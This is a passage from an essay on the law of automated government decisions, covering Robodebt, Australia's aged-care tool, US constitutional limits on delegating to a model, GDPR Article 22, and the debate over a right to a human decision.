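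The victims had to rely on ordinary administrative law. Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues point out in *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era* (2020) that Australia has no federal human rights charter. In February 2020, by contrast, a Dutch court was able to strike down an automated system for detecting welfare fraud as incompatible with human rights.

### The people in charge

A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. She called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and found that it was neither fair nor legal. Her findings on responsibility mostly concern what senior people knew and what they failed to do.

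Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averages in this way would require a change in the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the following year indicated that no new legislation was needed. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had been told earlier that legislation was needed. Holmes found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed, a finding Morrison rejected. Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading but stayed silent.

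The department had several later chances to stop. In 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averages did not prove a debt. The rulings remained unpublished, and the department neither appealed against them nor stopped sending demands. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to Campbell that year with detailed warnings, but the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards.

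The consequences for officials were modest. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that twelve current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached the code of conduct 97 times in total, but it could not impose penalties on those who had already left.

Taking staff out of the process made Robodebt worse. An officer who telephones an employer finds out that the shop assistant had no job in March, and a department that relies on telephone calls cannot pursue 20,000 people a week. But keeping staff in the process would not have been enough. Officials had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before Robodebt, and an officer told by those in charge to accept an average would have issued the same unlawful demand, only more slowly.

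The conduct of senior officeholders was the greater failure. They had legal advice, tribunal rulings and a warning from their own staff, and could have acted on any of these without understanding software. Requiring a human to approve every debt would probably have reduced the number of victims, but it would not have made averaging lawful.

Holmes did not recommend such a rule, but she asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework under which people would have a clear path to review, departmental websites would explain automated decisions in plain language, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. She also recommended that it consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Publishing the rules might have especially helped against Robodebt, because an accountant could have noticed its mistake, a division by 26.

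### An aged-care tool that staff could not overrule

The aged care system now in dispute involves many people, but they lack the power to decide. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, describes how the system worked in March. An assessor examined an older person and entered the results into a program, which determined the level of support. The assessor could not change the outcome. Anyone who asked for a review might wait up to 90 days, and the reviewer could not change the outcome either. The reviewer could only reassess the person and enter the new answers into the same program.

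Chaney told parliament that older Australians were finding their support slashed even though their condition was declining, The Medical Republic reported in *No more Robodebt*. Patricia Sparrow, head of the advocacy group Council on the Ageing, said people needed access to a real person with authority to change a decision.

A rule that only required a human to take part would not prevent this problem. The assessor meets the applicant and uses professional judgement about her health, but has no say in how much support she gets, which is the decision at issue. The British data-protection regulator's draft guidance likewise does not count data entry as meaningful involvement. Calling the result an official's decision is particularly misleading when the officials handling the case are forbidden to reach a different one.

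The government gave way after complaints, an Ombudsman investigation and what Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) calls "a Senate revolt" in August. But its change applies only to aged-care results that are "clearly incorrect". It may not help someone with an unusual combination of illnesses if an experienced assessor would have given them more support but could not show that the program had made a clear mistake.

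### A framework in preparation and a bill in parliament

The government consulted the public on a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies between November 2024 and January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, 2025, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*). In July 2026 it listed such a framework among its AI safety priorities, with the attorney-general in charge (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

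From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require privacy policies to describe the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make with personal information, and the kinds of information they use. This should help researchers and journalists. Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) mentions findings that at least 23 agencies used automated decision-making while only four explicitly disclosed it on their websites. But a pensioner will not learn from a general statement in a privacy policy that a program decided her case.

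Chaney introduced her own Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would:

- generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with specified exceptions;
- require a risk assessment before an agency automates significant administrative action;
- give affected people notice and a meaningful explanation;
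- require that humans be able to override high-risk systems;
- create a public register and let the Ombudsman review and audit the systems.

OPAX lists the bill as before parliament as of 7 September, the day Chaney introduced it, and records no votes. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards. A spokesperson for the attorney-general said consultations were continuing.

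The ban on automating discretion would not have stopped Robodebt, because dividing an annual income by 26 involves no discretion. An audit by the Ombudsman would have been more likely to stop it. The risk assessment would have been done by the same department that disregarded its lawyers, and it might well have assessed its own scheme favourably. For aged care, the power to override is the most useful provision, as long as the law counts the assessment tool as high-risk.

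The bill would regulate automation that other laws authorise, without granting any new power to automate. The existing deeming clauses would therefore remain, and agencies would have to meet the bill's conditions when they used them. Parliament could still exempt a particular scheme in a later statute, and the NDIS bill shows that it is willing to authorise automated discretion.

Chaney also wants quick internal reviews, and external reviewers who can decide cases themselves instead of rerunning the program. Both need enough staff. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that language models have already drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. If the government creates a right to quick review without funding more reviewers, an older person whose support has been cut may still wait months for someone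 with the power to restore it.

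## Does the United States Constitution forbid delegating power to machines?

The US Congress could copy Australia's deeming clauses, but a statute cannot waive the Constitution's limits on who may exercise federal power. The Constitution does not mention machines, so lawyers who doubt that agencies may leave decisions to software rely on three doctrines: nondelegation, the rules on appointing officers, and due process. None of them clearly forbids an agency from letting a model decide claims, but each rules out some ways of doing so.

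Suppose Congress sets up a fund for retired shipyard workers with asbestos diseases. Under the statute, each worker is entitled to "reasonable compensation" based on how much the disease limits daily life, and a federal agency sets the amounts. The agency rents a language model that reads 200,000 medical files a year and decides who is paid and how much. Luis Ortega, a former welder, has received $1,400 a month since 2022. In 2026 the model reads his latest lung test and stops the payments.

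### What Congress has to decide itself

Article I of the Constitution gives "all legislative Powers" to Congress, so Congress may not pass its lawmaking power to anyone else. It may let an agency work out the details if the statute contains an "intelligible principle", meaning that the statute makes clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. The test, which comes from a 1928 tariff case, is lenient. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for failing it since 1935.

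The leading recent case is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to raise an amount "sufficient" for this. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, objected that Congress had set no maximum. By six votes to three, the Court held that "sufficient" set a maximum as well as a minimum, because the statute also specified whom the fund should serve and which services it could subsidise.

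Ortega's fund would probably pass too, since Congress named the beneficiaries and said what the amounts should depend on. Whether a clerk or a model applies the standard hardly matters for this test, because the Court looks at what Congress wrote.

The American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr went further in *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* (2017). They argued that machine learning works only if officials program it with a clear goal, and that this goal will "certainly" satisfy the intelligible-principle test. This seems to confuse the officials' instructions to the machine with Congress's instructions to the agency. The principle has to come from Congress, and the Court held in 2001 that an agency cannot rescue an overly broad statute by limiting itself. The argument also fits the learning systems of 2017 better than Ortega's language model, whose developer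 chose its training goals long before the agency rented it. The agency may have added only a page of written instructions, which can be as vague as the statute.

### When a private company may advise

A separate doctrine prevents private bodies from governing. In *Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. It described this as delegation "in its most obnoxious form", because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the people they would regulate. In 1940, the Court upheld a later law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which an agency could approve, reject or change.

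The FCC's fund raised the same issue because a private non-profit company forecasts how much the fund will spend. The FCC divides this forecast by the revenue the telephone companies expect to get the rate they pay. If the forecast is $2 billion for a quarter and expected revenue is $8 billion, the rate is 25%, and a company with $10 million in revenue owes $2.5 million.

The Court accepted the FCC's use of a non-profit's forecasts because the non-profit is subordinate to the FCC, which appoints its board, approves its budget, forbids it to make policy and can revise its forecasts before they take effect. Consumers' Research replied that the FCC rubber-stamped the forecasts. The Court thought it enough that a forecast needs the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". It also doubted that a high approval rate proves much, since the two bodies may discuss the figures beforehand,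 or the task may be so narrow that they seldom disagree. The English judges who decided *Walsh* would have asked whether the official had exercised any judgement.

The company that supplies Ortega's model could be considered a private delegate. Coglianese and Lehr think algorithms avoid the main danger of private delegation because they have no interests of their own. But if the agency paid the vendor a share of the money saved by stopping payments, the vendor would have a conflict of interest much like the coal producers'. An agency can avoid this by building its own system. The American law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), cite a 2020 study of federal agencies that found they had built 53% of their AI applications in-house.

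For a rented model, the agency's control before a decision takes effect seems to matter most. If an official has to approve each refusal, even carelessly, the arrangement resembles the one the Court upheld in 1940. Refusals issued without an official's approval are harder to defend. The agency could argue that approving the model once approved everything it does, but the FCC keeps closer control over its non-profit than that. It approves new figures every quarter, has written detailed formulas for the subsidies, and requires the non-profit to ask when a rule is unclear. A model that sets its own threshold for how much breathlessness counts as disabling is settling an unclear rule, which the non-profit may not do.

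Ortega's lawyer could not strengthen the case by arguing that a vague statute and a rented model are unconstitutional in combination. A lower court accepted a similar argument against the FCC's fund, but the Supreme Court rejected it.

### Whether a model can do an officer's job

The Appointments Clause sets out how the federal government chooses "Officers of the United States". The president appoints principal officers with the Senate's consent, while Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers. Ordinary employees do not need to be appointed in these ways. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018), an officer is someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority.

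Cameron Elliot, an administrative law judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission, found that Raymond Lucia had misled prospective clients while marketing a retirement strategy called "Buckets of Money". Elliot imposed penalties of $300,000 and barred Lucia from the investment industry for life. The Commission's staff, not the commissioners, had hired Elliot. The Supreme Court held that the Commission's judges are officers because they take testimony, conduct trials, rule on evidence and can enforce orders to disclose it. Lucia was entitled to a new hearing before someone else.

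If the Commission chose not to review a judge's decision, the law "deemed" the decision to be the Commission's own. This counted against the validity of Elliot's appointment because it showed how much a judge could decide without the commissioners.

It makes more sense to read the Appointments Clause as reserving significant authority to officers, so that nobody may give that authority to a program. One could argue that the clause does not concern models because they hold no office, much as the Albanian judges found that the eligibility rules did not apply to Diella, but then an agency could escape the clause by replacing its judges with software. If the clause does reserve that authority, much depends on whose work the model takes over. Employees who are not officers already make many first decisions on benefit claims, and the clause probably does not stop a model from doing the same. It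 would be much riskier to replace the judge who hears Ortega's appeal and decides whether to believe his doctor.

Inferior officers also need a superior who can correct them. In *Arthrex* (2021), a panel of administrative patent judges had ruled against a company's patent, and the director of the patent office could not reverse them on his own. The Court held by five votes to four that judges appointed as inferior officers could not have such unreviewable authority, according to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Arthrex Inc*. It therefore let the director review their decisions. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *United States v. Arthrex, Inc* (2021), asked how far this requirement would extend, and whether a prosecutor would need a principal officer's approval to offer a plea deal.

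It seems to be enough that a superior can review decisions, even if the superior never does. The majority in *Arthrex* said the director "need not review every decision" as long as he had the discretion to do so. The Supreme Court repeated this in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), which concerned a panel of health experts whose recommendations determine which preventive services insurers must cover for free. The Court found that the health secretary supervised the panel adequately because he could dismiss its members at will and block its recommendations. The powers it counted included a review procedure that he could create by regulation.

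A supervisor's power to dismiss officials or review their decisions can influence them even when it isn't used. In *Braidwood*, the Court reasoned that officials who want to keep their jobs defer to whoever can dismiss them. A judge who knows that the director may review her decision also has a reason to take care over it. A model, however, will keep deciding the same way until someone reads its decisions and changes it. An agency that never checks its model may therefore comply with *Arthrex* while losing most of the benefit of supervision.

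Ortega's right to sue would not make up for a lack of supervision, because the Court requires a superior within the executive branch to supervise. The doctrine is meant to keep the president responsible for what the executive does. A president who ran the agencies through obedient software might satisfy the doctrine easily.

### What due process would give Ortega

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away someone's property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. A benefit that someone already receives can count as property. Ortega can therefore expect notice, reasons that he can dispute, and a neutral decision-maker. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the amount of procedure depends on three things:

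- how much he stands to lose;
- the risk of a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the cost to the government.

Coglianese and Lehr expect algorithms to do well under this test because they can reduce both mistakes and costs. If human examiners got 10% of the 200,000 files wrong and the model got only 6% wrong, 8,000 more people a year would get the right result. But 12,000 would still get the wrong one, and Ortega could hardly show that he was one of them without knowing which finding had ended his payments.

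Idaho used a software tool to allocate hours of home care to disabled people, and the tool drastically cut some people's hours without a meaningful explanation. In 2016, a federal judge held that the state had violated due process.

Citron argued in earlier work that courts applying the *Mathews* test misjudge the cost of checking software. They assume that an extra safeguard costs little in one case but a lot when extended to everyone. A thorough check of a program is expensive only once and then benefits everyone whose case the program decides. A $2 million audit of Ortega's model would cost $10 for each file the model processes in a year. Such a check might have revealed that Colorado's benefits system was ending health coverage for breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. The system contained more than 900 rules that had never undergone public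 consultation.

Coglianese and Lehr's account of reasons is less convincing for individual claims. They argue that officials may justify a regulation by showing that it best achieves a well-constructed goal, even if the algorithm cannot show what causes what. That may be enough for a general rule, but it is of little use to Ortega. He needs to know whether the model misread his lung test, and he cannot contest his result if he is told only that the model makes few mistakes overall.

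The model easily passes as free of personal bias because it has no money at stake and no grudge against him. Bias against a group is harder to deal with. Coglianese and Lehr observe that courts often cannot infer discriminatory intent from an opaque system without separate evidence of officials' hostility. They use this to argue that agencies may lawfully use machine learning, but it also means that claimants who suspect discrimination will have trouble proving it.

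### Do agencies still have the expertise?

Calo and Citron think that lawyers, including themselves in the past, miss a larger problem when they ask only how to restore notice, transparency and other safeguards. The usual justification for letting Congress give agencies so much power is that agencies have expertise Congress lacks and can respond flexibly to a complex world. An agency that relies on a system its staff do not understand gives up both advantages. Calo and Citron ask why a Congress that favoured automation would not hire the software company itself.

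Their main example is Arkansas, which in 2016 stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed and used an algorithm instead. The system reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Nearly half of the recipients were worse off, and some severely disabled people spent hours without access to food, a toilet or medicine. Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked and often lacked the expertise to detect its errors. A court then stopped the state from using it.

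Coglianese and Lehr regard machine learning as "just like any other machine", useful if "responsible human officials" deploy it properly. They assume that an agency has people who can choose a sensible goal and notice when the system fails. Calo and Citron dispute this, and the testimony from Arkansas supports them. But their evidence comes mostly from state agencies, and they acknowledge assuming that federal agencies are similar. Several of their examples also involve rules that programmers entered wrongly, whereas Coglianese and Lehr were defending machine learning.

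Coglianese and Lehr judge delegation by whether existing doctrine permits a use of software, while Calo and Citron judge it by whether the original reasons for trusting the agency, such as its expertise, still hold. Courts do not require expertise for delegation, because the intelligible-principle test applies to the statute rather than the agency's staff. Calo and Citron could therefore be right about legitimacy and still lose a lawsuit. They want agencies to choose tools that improve their expertise and responsiveness, and do not propose abolishing agencies or denying them technology.

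Better models complicate their argument but don't refute it. A model that reads lung tests more accurately than the agency's examiners brings more expertise to Ortega's case. But if the examiners stop reading lung tests, after some years nobody at the agency may be able to tell when the model is wrong.

### The White House's rules on high-impact AI

The executive branch set its own rules on AI in April 2025, in a White House memorandum known as M-25-21. The memorandum replaced the Biden administration's separate categories for systems that affect rights and systems that affect safety with a single "high-impact" category, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. The memorandum presumes that systems that decide on federal benefits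 are high-impact. A high-impact system remains in the category even if an official reviews its output.

Ortega's agency would have to test the model before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the staff who operate it. An official would have to accept the risk in writing. The agency would also have to provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, when appropriate, a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using high-impact systems that don't meet these requirements.

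These rules make an official answerable for putting the model into service, which is much less work than answering for 200,000 decisions a year. They do not require a human to decide Ortega's claim. An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver, as far as the law allows. Limited pilot programmes are exempt under certain conditions, and so are the intelligence agencies.

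A later administration can replace the memorandum as easily as this one replaced its predecessor's rules. Ortega probably could not sue to enforce it, because it is an instruction from the White House to the agencies. If his agency waived human review, he would have to persuade a court that due process entitles him to that review.

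## Should everyone have a right to a human decision?

In the United States, Luis Ortega would have to persuade a court that due process entitles him to human review. In the European Union, he could start from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to companies and most public authorities since May 2018. The article covers only some decisions and lets national parliaments make exceptions, although people often call it a right to a human decision.

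### What Article 22 covers

The article applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and either has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A tax assessment has legal effects because it creates a debt. The GDPR's preamble gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. An organisation may still leave such a decision to software if:

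- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person explicitly consents.

The second exception matters most for government. A tax office has no contract with taxpayers, and consent means little when the alternative is to go without a benefit. Authorities therefore depend on legislation, such as the provision that lets software assess the music teacher in Hanover. She can ask on her tax return for an official to decide instead, but that option comes from the German tax code, not Article 22.

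An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision must at least offer human intervention and let the person give their view and contest the decision. For automated decisions authorised by legislation, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures", but the EU's Court of Justice has since used the preamble to read the same three guarantees into that phrase. In most dealings with the state, Article 22 therefore gives people a right to have a human review an automated decision, but not to have a human make the original one.

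### When a score counts as the decision

The Court interpreted the article in December 2023, in a dispute over a credit score. A lender had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in outline but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the lender had refused the loan.

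The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could demand an explanation from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score, but not from SCHUFA itself. The Court also treated Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

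In February 2025, the Court made the explanation more useful. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand to know, in intelligible terms, which data the credit agency had used and how, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough.

Under these rulings, a public authority's decision can count as automated even if an official signs it. Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and told a lower court to examine how far advisers relied on the results. The test is harder to use against a score that only selects people for investigation, like the one at the French family benefits fund. Recipients would have to show that the selection itself affects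 them significantly. They would also need to know how often officials depart from the score, which usually only the authority knows.

### Changes in Brussels and London

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU data laws. The new text would list the conditions for automating decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to automated decisions. A company could also rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

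AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, fears that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

The three exceptions would remain, so the new opening words may change little in practice. The change to the contract exception matters more. A customer can currently argue that automation was not "necessary" because a clerk could have examined the application, but that argument would fail under the proposal. Public authorities would be less affected, since they rely mainly on legislation.

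The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which circulated among member states in February, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects this to happen in February 2027.

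Britain has already changed its version of this right. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has required safeguards for automated decisions, including human intervention, unless a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

This creates an odd incentive. If software alone refuses Anna Reed's housing benefit, she gains a statutory right to contest the refusal with a person. If an officer reads her file and refuses her after giving great weight to a risk score, she does not gain that right under this Act, even if the score was wrong. The SCHUFA judgment reduces this problem in the EU by treating an influential score as a decision, but British courts do not have to follow it.

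### Aziz Huq's case against a general right

Article 22 has encouraged proposals for a broader right that would let anyone insist on a human decision from the state. The Chicago law professor Aziz Huq gives the most thorough critique in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He argues that people choose the goals and training data of every learning system, so a right to *some* human involvement would always be met. The right would change something only if it required a person to look at the case after the machine has classified someone.

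Aziz Huq rejects each of the justifications for a right to a human decision. He tests the idea on a story told by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about someone such a right would seem to help. Catherine Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official looked into the result and found the error.

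He argues that machines usually make fewer mistakes overall than humans on tasks that both can do. In one study of arrests for domestic violence, 20% of the defendants whom judges released offended again, and the researchers estimated that an algorithm could have halved that figure. Errors by either machines or judges may fall more heavily on one racial group. Insisting on human judgement can also do harm. Under public pressure, Flint, Michigan, gave up software that was good at locating dangerous water pipes, and then found far fewer of them.

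**Participation and dignity.** Some people value taking part in a decision even if it makes no difference to the result. Aziz Huq replies that most defendants take part through a lawyer, and that those who represent themselves have to follow rules they barely understand. Facing a human decision-maker can also be humiliating. A welfare applicant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who may take a dislike to her, whereas a machine does not judge her in that way. Huq suspects that people want a human to decide partly out of habit, and that the next generation may not share this preference.

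The legal theorist Trevor Allan argues that the law can claim citizens' allegiance only if it lets them take part as morally responsible equals. Aziz Huq says he does not find this argument compelling, but admits that he may have no complete answer to it.

Taylor's best argument is that she had information the machine lacked. Aziz Huq accepts that a person helped her, but asks what would happen if everyone had the same right. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which had worked much like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some courts. Studies of probation officers found that risk predictions became less accurate when the officers overrode them.

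He also doubts that the right people would appeal. Wealth and education may predict who asks for a review better than the merits of the case do. He calls the undeserving applicants "Elizabeth Taylors" and expects some of them to succeed. Invented figures show how this could happen:

1. Software refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly.
2. Of these people, 300 ask for a review, including 40 whom the software wrongly refused.
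3. The reviewers correct 80% of the wrong refusals they see, which is 32.
4. They also overturn 15% of the 260 correct refusals, which is 39.
5. The number of errors rises from 100 to 100 − 32 + 39 = 107.

The result depends on how careful the reviewers are. If they overturned only 5% of the correct refusals, the total number of errors would fall to 81. The result also depends on counting all errors equally. If refusing a needy tenant is twice as bad as paying someone who does not qualify, the harm falls from 200 units to 2 × 68 + 39 = 175, so even the careless reviewers do more good than harm.

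Aziz Huq observes that states often act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, usually does not explain why it declines to hear a case. He adds that people do the reasoning behind software in advance, when they choose its goals and data.

**Individual treatment.** One objection to automated decisions is that software may judge people by statistics about others who resemble them. Aziz Huq answers that human officials generalise too and that software can take account of individual facts. He concedes that if an agency penalises people because their profile matches that of typical cheats, honest people gain nothing by being honest, so the penalty does not deter cheating. He considers deterrence the state's concern rather than the claimant's, but an honest claimant surely has an interest in being treated according to what she did.

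### A well-calibrated machine instead

Aziz Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, say, 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk go on to do the thing predicted. Huq uses the term more broadly, to mean that the system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the usual standards of the industry, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. Audits would enforce this better than individual complaints, because repairing the system helps everyone whose case it decides.

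He does not want machines to decide everything. Machines need enough past data and a measurable outcome to predict, and he thinks critics of automated teacher evaluation may be right that teaching has no such outcome. He also excluded decisions with an ethical component for the foreseeable future. Machines' lack of ability is no longer enough to justify that exclusion, because language models can already discuss moral considerations and apply vague standards to individual letters.

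His argument is strongest for predictions, such as whether a prisoner will offend again. Nobody knows the answer when the official decides, and a hunch adds little to a good statistical model. But Taylor's case depended on a fact that someone could check. So did Deanna Amato's Robodebt case, in which her pay records showed that she owed almost none of the money demanded. Evidence about probation officers who override forecasts reveals little about what happens when an official checks the relevant records.

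Taylor should also be able to challenge an error in her own case, even if the system that classified her is sound overall. Aziz Huq compares a primary focus on system flaws to criminal trials, where society accepts that juries will convict some innocent people. But a convicted person can still appeal on the ground that she is innocent, and a court would not dismiss her appeal because most convictions are sound. Benefits law often entitles an applicant to a sum of money, and the agency still owes it to her if the software was right about everyone else. Audits should therefore supplement her remedy rather than replace it.

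### Coglianese on better decisions and empathy

Cary Coglianese, who defended algorithmic government with David Lehr, supports Aziz Huq's position in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. He thinks people should be able to demand the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. He notes that eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and that customers who have used the system are more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute. He expects people may one day claim a right to a *machine* decision where machines are more reliable.

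The record of some human adjudicators supports this prediction. *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* (Coglianese 2023) cites a study of disability claims in a single American office, where some of the fifteen most active judges granted fewer than 10% of claims and others granted more than 90%. A claimant assigned to one of the strictest judges might well have preferred a consistent computer program.

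But "better" can mean several things. A system may be faster, more consistent or more accurate on average, yet worse at noticing unusual cases. Somebody has to decide which of these qualities matters most for housing benefit, and an individual cannot sue for a better decision until the law defines what counts as one.

Coglianese himself thinks accuracy is not enough. The American due process test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* weighs errors and costs but gives almost no weight to listening. He proposes a right to human empathy, under which courts could require agencies to offer people contact and assistance when software makes a grave decision about them. Automation could free officials for this work. According to one study he cites, American federal employees spend only about 2% of their time communicating with people outside their agencies.

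However, empathy can be cruel when it comes from someone with no authority to help. Australia's aged-care assessors could listen to an older person but could not change the result. A refusal may be harder to bear from a sympathetic official who can only explain it than from a letter. Coglianese's proposal would be more convincing if the person who listened could also correct the decision, or at least pause it until someone else had reviewed it.

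### The case for the right

Dorothea Mund (2022), in *Das Recht auf menschliche Entscheidung* ("The Right to a Human Decision"), derives such a right from Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. She relies on the administration's duties to follow the law and investigate the facts, and on the right to a fair procedure in which the person affected can take part.

Mund welcomes automation in principle, because it can make administration more efficient and treat like cases alike. The right she proposes therefore lets software decide some matters entirely by itself. In most cases, though, either a human official must decide, or a person must review the automated decision if the system flags it or the citizen asks. She thinks the possibility of going to court is enough on its own in only a few cases.

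Aziz Huq would object that human review may increase the number of errors. Mund's argument about investigation withstands this objection better than her arguments about how machines apply the law. Her book describes software as not knowing the legal rule it applies, which was fair for the systems of 2020 but is harder to maintain for language models that can interpret a statute. The duty to investigate concerns what an authority does when a fact is missing from its records. A better model may generate good questions, but someone may still have to telephone an employer, visit a flat or decide whom to believe.

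Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, both American law professors, make a more modest argument in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They argue that individuals should have a right to challenge AI decisions, alongside audits and other controls on the system as a whole. They distinguish contest procedures in two ways. A law can prescribe exact steps and deadlines or set only a general standard. It can also provide only a procedure or define what makes a decision wrong as well.

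Article 22 provides a way to contest a decision but sets no deadline and no test that the decision must pass. The missing test matters less in public law, since the housing statute already sets the conditions under which Anna Reed qualifies. She needs notice that software made the decision, an explanation specific enough to answer, and someone with the power to change the result.

The right to contest avoids much of Aziz Huq's criticism. It does not depend on humans making better decisions, and the reviewer must respond to a particular argument instead of reconsidering everything on instinct. His concern about who complains still applies. The right also leaves open whether the reviewer must be human. A second AI system could review the challenge, often more quickly. But if it shares a supplier or training data with the first, it may repeat the same mistake, and the agency may have nobody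 left who can recognize it. France already forbids authorities from deciding an appeal by algorithm alone.

Other defenders care less about results. They think that someone whom the state harms should be able to tell an official so face to face. This view is close to Allan's argument, and to what Tasioulas and the defenders of equity and mercy have said about responsibility and compassion. Evidence about accuracy cannot refute this view. It also has practical support from research on procedural justice, associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, which finds that people are more willing to obey the law when they feel that officials have treated them fairly. Aziz Huq notes that other researchers have recently challenged this evidence.

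Being heard has value, but that does not support a right to a human decision in every case. Few people want to discuss a parking permit with an official. The value of being heard is also a better argument for a hearing than for a decision on the papers, in which an official may spend only a few minutes reading the file and never meets the applicant.

### Do people want a human?

Surveys usually find that people prefer humans for serious decisions, but the preference depends on what they expect from humans and machines. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans to rate the fairness of legal proceedings before human and AI judges. Respondents rated the proceedings before human judges as fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. An AI proceeding with a hearing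 could seem as fair as a human proceeding without a hearing.

The reasons behind the ratings pose a problem for defenders of the right. Respondents seemed to favour human judges mainly because they expected more accurate results and more thorough consideration, and less because they thought only a human could understand a litigant's point of view. If so, part of the preference may fade as AI systems gain a reputation for accuracy. Mandeep Dhami's research suggests otherwise, because the offenders in it preferred a human judge even if that meant more errors. Those offenders had been judged themselves, whereas the participants in Chen's experiments were reading about imaginary cases.

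Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020) found in a Dutch survey that people often rated automated high-stakes decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. It also matters whether people trust the humans who would otherwise decide. In an American experiment, Susan Miller and Lael Keiser (2021) found that Black respondents viewed automated traffic enforcement more favourably when the local police force had few Black officers. This supports Aziz Huq's point that a human decision is not always more dignified.

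People seem to agree more about appeals. In a British survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2025, about two thirds of respondents said they would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal to a human against its decisions. A system in which a machine decides first could still meet that condition. But appealing takes time and nerve, so the survey may not show how many people would do it.

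### A first decision or an appeal?

The practical argument for a right of appeal to a human is that it requires far fewer staff than having officials decide every case. Suppose an agency decides 200,000 claims a year. If officials spend half an hour on each, the agency needs 100,000 working hours, or about 62 full-time staff. If software decides first and refuses 20,000 people, and a quarter of them ask for a one-hour review by an official, the agency needs 5,000 hours, or about three staff.

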